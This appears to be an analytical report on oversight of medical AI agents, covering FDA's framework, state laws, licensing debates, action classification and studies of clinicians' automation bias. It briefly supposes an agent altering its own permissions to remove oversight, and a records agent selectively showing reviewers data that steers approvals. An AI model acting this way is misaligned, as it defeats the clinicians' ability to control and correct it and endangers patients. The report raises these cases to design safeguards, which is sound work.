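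For the medication service, a safety test could check whether the agents escalate when a patient mentions fainting. A proficiency test could check whether they account for kidney function, and a reliability test could check whether they reach the same decision when the patient phrases the request differently. The agent-specific element includes staying within safe limits when planning, recognising when a tool has failed, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action. This last skill is the closest item on FDA's list to prior approval, but it tests only whether the agent stops, not whether the person who receives the case examines it properly.

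The second stage, clinical confirmation, would use real or realistic practice. Innolitics gives five methods in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- Testing the device on data from past patients.
- "Shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live clinic but staff do not see its outputs.
- Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
- Clinicians' judgments of its work on real cases.
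- A prospective clinical study, which could be a randomised trial.

FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Shadow deployment seems a sensible minimum for the medication service, because the hospital could compare the agents' proposed renewals with what its doctors prescribed. But it would reveal little about automation bias, since no reviewer would see the proposals.

When no single answer is correct, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard needs care because two systems with the same average error rate can expose a hospital to very different risks. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, whereas an agent with a faulty rule about potassium could make the same mistake with every patient. Before making either comparison, developers need a passing score, and Lenz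 points out that FDA does not explain how they should define the design requirements from which they would derive it.

The third stage is reassessment after sale. FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift, a change in performance over time. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of a model in one population. The firm advises developers who would save money from the change, but its argument about versions is sound, particularly when the supplier of the underlying model can update it without involving the device developer.

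Patients bear the extra uncertainty, so the trade is worth making only if someone can detect a problem quickly and stop the agent. FDA has not decided who that would be. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is asking how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. It is also asking whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this, though Hall Render notes that FDA recognises these would need evaluation too. Lenz doubts how far FDA will go. FDA has accepted in principle that data collected after sale can fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to allow this. The new monitoring ideas may also need new legal powers.

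### What physicians, hospitals, companies and patients want

FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The sharpest disagreement about human oversight is over who should check these systems. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation.

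The providers are right that developers should handle evaluation before sale, because a clinic cannot run thousands of benchmark cases or inspect a supplier's model. But some failures arise only in the hospital, for example when its records are incomplete or its reviewers are overloaded, and the developer may not know about them. Rules that put every duty on the developer would leave nobody responsible for these problems.

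Business groups broadly accept the two risk scales but want FDA to limit how it uses them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), submitted by a federation whose members include device manufacturers and health systems, asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that abrupt boundaries between risk levels would encourage manufacturers to design around them and neglect the actual risks. It also prefers testing for specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which could suggest that a system has general, human-like ability. For the medication service, a hospital would learn more from a certificate limited to renewing named blood pressure medicines than from one declaring the system competent in primary care.

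The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It wants FDA to consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a human reviewer is present and how qualified that person is. This could reward developers who design for real review, but it could also let a developer claim lower risk by naming a reviewer who has no time to read the cases. FDA should therefore ask for evidence of how often reviewers catch errors.

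*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented. Their priorities were clearer in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices after sale, which drew more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting of problems, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules.

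### Would FDA be judging a doctor's duties?

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that the competency approach has led some legal experts to question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and to expect confusion between regulators. In 2024, RAPS reported that some members of FDA's own advisory committee questioned whether the agency should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

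The objection is weaker when FDA evaluates a product before sale. Federal law protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device, but software is not a practitioner, and FDA already decides whether devices that diagnose or treat patients are safe and effective. Giving software an exam like the ones doctors take does not by itself turn that review into medical licensing. Lenz also thinks the premarket proposals fit within existing processes.

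It is stronger when FDA would have to decide how a clinic uses the agent. States normally decide whether a patient needs to see a doctor before a renewal and which professionals may supervise the agent. FDA could authorise a product for use with a supervising clinician, while a state allowed it to run without one or banned it. In a workable division, FDA would specify the conditions under which it found the product safe, and states would decide whether and where clinics may use it under those conditions or stricter ones.

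### Decisions that states reserve to a person

Several states already require a human decision in certain situations. The example laws below differ in how specifically they describe what the person must do.

| State law | Decision | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Insurers denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed doctor or other competent professional must decide, after considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances |
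| Texas SB 815, passed in 2025 | Adverse decisions in insurance review | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | Insurers' denials on grounds of medical necessity | The medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgment |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025 | Psychotherapy | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it generates |
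| Texas SB 1188, passed in 2025 | Diagnosis and treatment recommendations | A practitioner who uses AI for these must review the records it creates |

The insurance laws mainly restrict refusals, so an agent may often approve a request without human review. This is reasonable for coverage, where a wrong approval costs the insurer money but a wrong refusal can deprive the patient of treatment. The same approach would be a poor model for prescribing, because a wrong approval can injure the patient. A refusal can also harm a patient who runs out of tablets, so a rule for the medication service has to address both approvals and refusals.

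Arizona's wording is easier to enforce than a bare requirement that a physician "make" the decision, because an inspector could look for signs of individual review, such as whether the medical director opened the patient's file. But none of these laws sets a minimum review time per case or requires insurers to measure how often reviewers disagree with the software.

State insurance law also generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal rules cover some of the remaining patients. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal programme for older and disabled people, a physician or other appropriate professional must review a denial based on medical necessity. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, uses companies with AI tools to screen requests for certain services, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to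 refuse a request.

### Should an AI system hold a licence?

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the policy, which distinguishes AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine itself. The policy continues the AMA's June position that AI should assist and should not be an autonomous decision-maker in patient care or insurance coverage. The policy is not law, and an association of physicians has an interest in who may do physicians' work. But the AMA also has a serious argument about accountability, since a medical board can question a doctor and end that doctor's career, and these measures would have little effect on software.

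A November 2025 viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by Medical Dialogues, argues that FDA's framework has mostly served narrow, well-defined tasks and fits generative AI poorly. It proposes licensing clinical AI in a similar way to clinicians, so that accountability grows with its use. Innolitics reports that FDA's paper cites another licensing framework, by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. A licence could limit an agent to certain medicines, require a period of supervised work and expire unless the agent passed a new assessment. Device clearance does not normally require an agent to complete a supervised period before it works independently.

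Licensing an AI agent differs from licensing a doctor because a developer can replace the agent's model overnight. A licence would therefore have to apply to a specified version and configuration, with retesting after significant changes. A company would also have to be responsible for the agent, because only a company can pay a fine, warn patients or withdraw the product.

Calling an agent "licensed" could also mislead patients, who may reasonably assume that a professional is responsible for its decisions. The AMA has asked Congress to ban companies from portraying chatbots as licensed clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026), and California has restricted such claims since January 2026.

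A state could avoid this by issuing a permit to the organisation that runs the agent. For the medication service, the permit could name the medicines and software version it covers, the clinician in charge, and the circumstances in which the hospital must stop automatic renewals. The state could then suspend the permit if the hospital left its reviewers without enough time or authority, even if the agent still met FDA's requirements.

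## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Apart from a few rules, mostly on insurance denials, neither European nor American law lists the medical actions that an AI agent may take only with a person's approval. A hospital or standards committee therefore has to write that list. It can sort actions into four classes: those a person must approve first, those a person supervises live, those a person reviews later, and those the agent is prohibited from taking. Approval doesn't lift a prohibition, so a person has to do prohibited work from the start.

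### Why the action is the unit to classify

A single agent can look up a record, draft an order and send it, and these steps carry very different risks. If a hospital required prior approval for everything the hypothetical medication service does, a clinician would have to approve every look-up of a potassium result. If the hospital instead reviewed everything afterwards, because most of the work is clerical, prescriptions would reach pharmacies before anyone had read them.

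Many hospitals are not set up to classify actions. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that gives advice, so they ask how to validate a model's output and present it to clinicians. Validation can show how often the medication agent proposes the right renewal, but the hospital still has to decide whether the agent should be able to send one or change a medication list. The chapter gives changing a medication list as an example of a step that agents take without individual approval.

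Each entry on the list should describe an effect. "Prescribing" is too broad, because it covers both a repeat of last month's tablets and a first course of chemotherapy. "Send a renewal of a listed blood pressure medicine at the same dose" is narrow enough to test. Listing every tool call would be too detailed, since a single task can involve dozens. A workable rule is to list any step that changes a record, commits someone's time or money, reaches a patient or another organisation, or discloses private information.

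### Five criteria

Five properties of an action bear on how much oversight it needs:

- Severity: how badly a wrong action could hurt someone.
- Reversibility: whether staff can undo it. They can cancel an appointment, but they can't make an insurer forget a diagnosis.
- Time to correct: how long staff have between the action and the harm.
- Uncertainty: how often the agent is wrong on this kind of case, and how much relevant information it may lack.
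- The patient's ability to notice: whether the patient would spot the error and know whom to tell.

People tend to overlook the last of these. A patient can see that an appointment clashes with his job. But if he receives his usual lisinopril tablets when his potassium has risen to a dangerous level, the packet looks right and he may feel well. Patients also differ in their ability to notice mistakes, and someone with dementia may not notice a wrong appointment either.

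It is safer to apply the criteria in order than to add them into a single score, because in a score, being easy to undo on paper could offset a risk of death. If an error could cause serious harm before anyone corrected it, the action needs prior approval, unless waiting would be more dangerous than the error. Later review is enough when the harm would be mild, staff can reverse the action and the patient would probably notice a mistake. Live supervision suits actions that unfold over minutes, such as a conversation, because a person can still change the outcome.

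Some actions need the exception for dangerous delays. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) describes a system that senses when a patient is about to get out of bed and has a mobile robot interact with the patient to prevent unsafe attempts. If a nurse had to approve the robot's response first, the patient might fall before the nurse did so.

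A rough calculation can test these judgments. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *H* the harm that staff could not prevent by correcting it later, *c* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and *R* the cost of the review, including delay. Prior approval is worthwhile when

*p × c × H > R*

Suppose staff need 20 minutes to fix a wrong appointment, while checking a booking takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. Requiring approval then saves staff time only if more than about 6% of bookings are wrong. Now suppose the hospital treats a serious injury as equal to 50,000 minutes of staff time, and checking a prescription renewal takes three minutes. With the same catch rate, approval is worthwhile if more than about one renewal in 13,000 would cause such an injury. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, the hospital would need about 40,000 renewals in a row without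 a serious injury.

These figures are invented, and putting a price on an injury is a moral choice. But the two thresholds are so far apart that even a tenfold change in the price would not close the gap. In the formula, approval has no value if reviewers catch no errors, and how many they catch depends on how the hospital designs the review.

### How two scales grade autonomy

Ragusa and colleagues reviewed systems for monitoring and helping people at home. They graded each system by how closely its decisions led to action:

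- A0: the system senses, predicts or relays data without supporting a decision.
- A1: it analyses, alerts or recommends, and people keep the authority to act.
- A2: it proposes, prepares, coordinates or triggers an action that requires a person's authorisation or supervision.
- A3: it carries out an action relevant to care without immediate human confirmation, within set rules.

FDA's four levels, which run from non-directive information (1) to fully autonomous action (4), divide the same behaviour at different points.

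| What the system does | Home-monitoring scale | FDA's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a risk score | A1 | 1 |
| Tells a patient to go to an emergency department | A1, if the patient counts as the person who decides | 2 |
| Prepares an order that waits for a signature | A2 | 3, or arguably 2 |
| Acts while a person watches and can intervene | A2 or A3 | 3 |
| Acts with no person involved | A3 | 4 |

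FDA's scale handles advice to patients better. A frightened person will probably follow instructions from a hospital's system, so an instruction can have nearly the same effect as an action. A2 has the same weakness as FDA's third level because it covers both prior approval and live supervision. Neither scale has a level for prohibited actions, because both describe what systems do without specifying what should be allowed.

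Another limit of the home-monitoring scale is that it gives each system a single grade, which is useful for surveying a field, but a hospital buying a system needs a grade for each action. Ragusa and colleagues gave each system the highest level it had demonstrated. The medication service books blood tests without confirmation, so it could earn an A3, the same grade as a service that prescribed on its own.

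### What the review of 93 systems found

The 93 systems came from journal articles and conference papers published between 2018 and early 2026. Sixty-seven of them (72%) were at A1. Four were at A0, 14 at A2 and eight at A3.

Only four systems had reached sustained use, and all four were at A1. They monitored cancer symptoms, chronic heart failure, residents of assisted-living communities, and lung function after a transplant. In the transplant system, software prompts patients to test their breathing at home. When a reading crosses a threshold, the software alerts clinicians, who decide what to do. Of the 22 systems at A2 or A3, only seven had reached a pilot, and none had gone further.

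Ragusa and colleagues suggest that A1 systems may mature more easily because a person remains the last step before action. They caution that the pattern does not show that autonomy held the other systems back. Only four systems were in sustained use, which is too few to support a much stronger conclusion. The review also covers published research on home care, so it is weak evidence about commercial agents that renew prescriptions or file insurance requests.

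Machine learning became more common in these systems after 2020, but the share of systems at A2 or A3 did not rise steadily. It was 26% in 2018–2020, 14% in 2021–2023 and 27% in 2024–2026. Designers set a system's authority separately from its predictive ability, and a hospital can do the same for each action.

The review also counted arrangements such as oversight, override, audit and safety limits as governance. It sensibly did not accept data protection alone as evidence that anyone governed a system's decisions. Encryption keeps a patient's record private but does not stop a wrong renewal. Of the seven pilots at A2 or A3, six combined several kinds of governance. The seventh, a diabetes platform for children that uses a humanoid robot, relied on a human in the loop.

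### The AMA's framework for agents in clinical functions

In October 2026 the AMA released a governance framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its basic principle is that such agents must be supported by evidence and must keep performing well (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Becker's Hospital Review summarized the AMA position in a headline saying that agentic AI "must earn clinical authority through evidence". The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

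Separating the task from the situation is useful because the same task can carry different risks. Renewing lisinopril at the same dose is much riskier for a woman who has just become pregnant than for a stable 67-year-old man, because the drug can injure a fetus. An agent could have authority to renew the prescription for the man but not for the woman. The requirement to keep performing well is also important because it implies that an agent can lose authority it has already earned.

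Two weeks later, the AMA returned to accountability with a second framework, which sets out who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures that involve AI in care (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). A hospital should decide who is responsible for an action when it classifies that action. If nobody is willing to answer for an agent's renewals, the hospital has a good reason not to let the agent send them.

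The October principle is in some tension with the AMA's other positions. In a framework published in August with the Digital Medicine Society, the association accepted that individual tasks will change as technology advances, but Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes the AMA as adamant that humans must stay in the loop. Its summer policies also call for regulations requiring physicians to lead any use of AI in healthcare, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. These positions are compatible if an agent earns the authority to perform a task while a physician stays responsible for the treatment, but they conflict if enough evidence could one day let an agent treat patients with no physician involved.

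The principle also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In June the AMA committed to working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluating and validating decision-support tools. Those standards could partly answer the question.

### Fixed limits, earned authority and adjustable thresholds

A fixed limit reserves an action for people, however well the software performs. The AMA's summer policies take this approach to insurance coverage. A resolution put to the AMA in 2026 proposed model laws that would extend it to prescribing and managing care, by barring AI from acting in place of a physician. Inspectors can enforce such a limit easily because one case is enough to prove a breach, whatever the vendor's statistics show. But doctors may have to keep doing routine work after agents have become better at it, while patients wait.

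Earned authority avoids that problem but needs someone independent to judge the evidence, as well as a safe way to collect it.

With adjustable thresholds, software determines case by case whether an action needs a person's approval. It estimates the risk and its own confidence, and requests approval only when the risk is too high or the confidence too low. Reviewers can then spend their time on the doubtful cases. TeleXAI-R, one of the systems that Ragusa and colleagues reviewed, works partly in this way, combining estimates of patients' risk with alerts that take the model's confidence into account.

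An agent can report high confidence because it is missing information that would have lowered it. For example, if the records agent returns an old medication list, the medication agent finds no conflict and reports high confidence in a dangerous renewal. Confidence thresholds are also easy to change quietly. A manager who wants to clear a backlog could lower the required confidence from 95% to 90% and remove hundreds of cases from review without anyone formally reclassifying the action.

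A hospital can use all three methods if it uses each for a different purpose. It should use fixed limits to define which actions are prohibited, and evidence to decide when an action can move to a class with less oversight. It should use the agent's confidence only to add review. For example, it can send a booking to a clerk when confidence is low, but a prescription that needs prior approval should still need it however high the confidence is.

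### Classifying the medication service

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical service. It includes actions that the service does not perform now but that a vendor or manager might want to add.

| Action | Class | Reason | Hand the case to a person when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity and ask about symptoms and medicines | Live supervision | A missed answer affects every later step, and a nurse can correct it during the conversation | The patient asks for a person, fails the identity check or reports a warning sign |
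| Open a case and pass tasks between agents | Later review | It has no direct effect on the patient | An agent fails to respond, or two agents report conflicting facts |
| Read medication lists, allergies and test results | Later review | Approving each look-up would take too long, but staff can't undo a disclosure, so the agent may open only the current patient's file | The record is missing or contradicts the patient |
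| Draft a renewal and a blood test order | Later review | A draft has no effect until a clinician accepts it | The last result was abnormal, or the medicine is not on the hospital's list |
| Send a same-dose renewal to a pharmacy | Prior approval | Harm can be serious, the patient may not notice, and staff can cancel only until he collects the tablets | A new result or symptom arrives after approval |
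| Place the blood test order | Prior approval | The reviewer needs to judge it together with the renewal | The patient says another clinic has done the test |
| Refuse a renewal | Prior approval | The patient could run out of tablets | The patient has less than three days' supply |
| Book, move or cancel the blood test | Later review | The patient can see a wrong time and change it | The test would fall after the tablets run out |
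| Send a reminder in approved wording | Later review | Errors are usually mild and visible | The patient replies with a symptom or a question about treatment |
| Change the medication or allergy list | Prior approval | Other clinicians will rely on it | The patient and the record disagree about an allergy |
| Start a medicine, change a dose or renew an opioid | Prohibited | It calls for a fresh assessment, and the hospital has tested the service only on simple renewals | Always |
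| Change the renewal rules or an agent's permissions | Prohibited | An agent could remove its own oversight | Always, with an alert to the person responsible for the service |

The entry for the blood test order is the easiest to dispute. An unnecessary potassium test costs little and rarely hurts anyone, so a hospital could reasonably let the agent order the test itself. Prior approval makes sense here mainly because the clinician already has the case open and a missing test would make the renewal unsafe.

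### Writing escalation conditions

An escalation condition works best when software can detect it and an inspector can confirm it. "If the last potassium result was above the limit set by the hospital's clinicians" meets this standard, while "if the case is complex" leaves the agent to decide what complex means. An agent should still be free to escalate for other reasons, such as low confidence.

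The rule also has to name who receives the case, how soon they must respond and what happens in the meantime. In the medication service, a conflicting record could go to the prescriber on duty. If the prescriber has not answered by the end of the day and the patient is about to run out of tablets, the case could pass to the on-call doctor. A missing reply should never count as approval. It should not count as refusal either, because a patient whose request is waiting in a queue can go without treatment that nobody decided to withhold.

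Each added condition for escalation also sends more work to the same reviewers. If a hospital escalated every case in which a patient mentioned feeling tired, reviewers might miss the few urgent cases among hundreds of others. If the volume is too high, the hospital should add staff or openly narrow the conditions, so that reviewers do not start skimming.

### Cases that do not fit neatly into a class

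Several harmless steps can add up to a clinical decision. Suppose the scheduling agent moves the patient's blood test by three weeks because the clinic is full, then moves it again after he asks for a morning appointment, and again when a nurse is ill. Each change needs only later review, and a clerk checking any one of them would find nothing wrong. Together, the changes leave him on lisinopril without a kidney or potassium test for two more months. A doctor would recognise that as a decision to go without monitoring.

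The hospital can deal with this by setting limits on the whole case as well as on each action. It could require a clinician's approval for any change that puts the test more than 30 days after its original date, however many moves it took. More generally, if a clinician who took all the steps at once would be making a clinical decision, staff can put the sequence in the same class as that decision.

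Choosing what to show the reviewer can have a similar effect. If the patient has 12 recent blood pressure readings and the records agent passes on only the three lowest, the clinician will probably approve the renewal. The clinician formally makes the decision, but the agent's selection largely determines it. Retrieval can stay under later review only if a fixed rule determines what the agent shows, such as every reading from the past six months.

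Urgent advice sometimes can't wait for a person's approval. Lisinopril can, in rare cases, make the face and tongue swell enough to block breathing. If the patient describes this to the intake agent, the agent should tell him to call an ambulance immediately, even though an instruction with such serious consequences would normally need approval. Clinicians can approve the wording and the triggering symptoms in advance, and the agent can alert the supervising nurse as it gives the instruction.

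An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing. Ragusa and colleagues point out that a system with some autonomy has to decide when to "remain silent", as well as when to prompt, escalate or hand over. If a patient mentions dizziness and the intake agent thanks him and closes the conversation, none of its actions looks risky. The list therefore needs an entry for closing a case after a patient has reported a symptom. Requiring a nurse's approval first would be reasonable, since the nurse could read the exchange in about a minute.

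A doctor might sign one instruction in January that authorises every same-dose renewal for stable patients until December. The doctor has approved a rule without seeing any of the renewals, so the hospital should classify them under later review and require the corresponding evidence, even though a vendor could describe this as prior approval. The same applies when a reviewer accepts 40 renewals with one click without opening them.

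## Designing human review that catches errors

Prior approval protects patients only if reviewers notice wrong proposals, and in experiments clinicians often miss them. In one simulation, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty messages an AI had drafted for their patients. The number of errors reviewers catch depends partly on what they can see, how much time they have and what happens when they disagree. A hospital controls all three and can measure the result by planting known errors among real cases.

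### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by its effect: it works if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Naming a reviewer is therefore not enough. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, list what the person must have: power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For someone who reviews medical agents, this comes down to five practical conditions:

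- Information: the reviewer can see the patient data behind a proposal and can tell what is missing.
- Competence: the reviewer could have made the decision without the agent.
- Time: the reviewer can open the record and read it before deciding.
- Authority: the reviewer can refuse a proposal or stop the agents without asking a manager or the vendor.
- A reason to disagree: refusing a bad proposal costs the reviewer no more than accepting it.

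Hospitals can easily neglect the last condition, which the EU's rules on assigning reviewers do not mention. If accepting a renewal takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation and a phone call, a tired doctor will probably accept doubtful cases. Ranking reviewers by the number of cases they clear has the same effect. A hospital could ask for the same short entry for both decisions and give reviewers credit for the errors they catch.

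Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### How often clinicians miss wrong AI output

The experiment closest to prior approval is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed 66.6% of those four, and only one doctor dealt with them all. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. Four errors are too few for a precise rate, but at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, so a few careless people can't explain the result.

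*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial from Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

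NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the average across all participants. The course did not stop wrong advice from misleading these physicians. However, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*

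Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's errors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

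AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in Britain's health service typically found 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. In the hypothetical medication service, a draft that omits a new symptom could similarly lead the prescriber to overlook it.

Other studies found less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 observations the pathologist did worse by adopting its error. The AI's accuracy therefore explains much of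 the low overall figure, although the pathologists also seem to have resisted most of its mistakes.

Differences between professions and tasks make it harder to apply the results elsewhere. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. Errors may also be rarer in clinics than in studies, where researchers often make a quarter or half of the advice wrong. A reviewer in a clinic may see dozens of sound proposals before a bad one. A hospital therefore cannot use published catch rates to predict how its own reviewers will perform on prescription renewals.

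### Explanations and citations

An explanation can make a wrong proposal more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones.

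The citations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Among physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, 23 of 25 kept their answer when no source seemed to support the AI. When at least one source did seem to support it, only 8 of 23 kept theirs. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference.

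The medication service should therefore show the reviewer the patient's data before the agent's reasons. The screen could begin with the latest potassium result, its date and a link to the original record. A fixed rule, rather than the agent, should also list any missing data, such as a kidney test in the past 12 months. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, explains that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to recognise something that isn't on the page.

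### Loss of skill after routine AI use

Reviewers who rarely make a kind of decision themselves may become worse at judging it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

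A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for inexperienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for patients and other factors. The trial could have missed a modest loss, and three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved trainees' later performance, though they studied only six endoscopists.

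The evidence is too mixed to assume that AI use erodes skill, and none of these studies concerns prescribing. But an endoscopist using AI still performs the whole procedure, whereas a doctor who approves renewals no longer prepares them, so any loss of skill could be greater for the doctor. As an inexpensive precaution, a hospital could have each reviewer prepare some renewals from scratch every month. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided performance but acknowledges that researchers still need to test the idea.

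### How many proposals one person can check

Suppose the agents make 1,000 proposals a day and 2% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the 20 wrong proposals misses 6, and one who catches 40% misses 12. In general, if *N* is the number of proposals, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches,

*errors missed = N × e × (1 − c)*

Checking all 1,000 at 30 seconds each takes 500 minutes, or more than eight hours without a break. In those 30 seconds, the reviewer has to open the record, find the last blood test, compare the medication list and decide. The table shows how many reviewers the hospital would need if each reviewer could spend five hours a day on careful review.

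| Time per proposal | Review hours per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.3 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 33.3 | 7 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| 4.5 minutes | 75 | 15 |

The last row uses 4.5 minutes, the average time clinicians took to edit each AI-drafted note in a simulation reported in *For the record*. A renewal may take less time, but the hospital should check before it decides on staffing.

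A rule that caps the number of cases each reviewer checks per day is easier to enforce than one that requires "sufficient reviewers". The cap should equal the minutes available for review divided by the minutes a careful check takes. At five hours a day and three minutes per case, it is 100. Proposals beyond the cap go to another prescriber or wait, with urgent ones first. To estimate how long a careful check takes, the hospital should time the reviewers who catch planted errors, because an average across all reviewers would include people who skim.

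Evidence for workload caps is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave up a correct judgment about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but time pressure made their resulting estimates worse. A cap gives reviewers the chance to check properly but does not ensure that they will.

A high rate of agreement between doctors and agents proves little. If 2% of proposals are wrong, someone who accepts everything without reading it will agree with the agents 100% of the time and be right in 98% of cases. Physician agreement rates from Utah's prescription trial need to be interpreted with the same caution.

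### Concentrating on selected cases

A hospital can catch more errors in the same review time by having reviewers spend more of it on doubtful cases. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer has 500 minutes to check them. A reviewer who read everything would have 30 seconds for each proposal and, at a catch rate of 40%, would miss 12 errors. If screening software flagged 200 proposals, including 16 of the wrong ones, the reviewer could instead spend two and a half minutes on each flagged proposal. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 85%, about six errors would get through, including the four that the software failed to flag.

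These figures are invented, but a large Swedish trial of breast screening supports the general approach. AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that among 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the cases and how much from marking the images.

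A radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial. Under prior approval, reviewers should likewise give every case at least a basic check, and a longer one if the software flags it. Under later review, a hospital can leave most unflagged cases unread, but it should read a random sample of them, since otherwise nobody would find out which errors the software fails to flag.

### Judging the case before seeing the proposal

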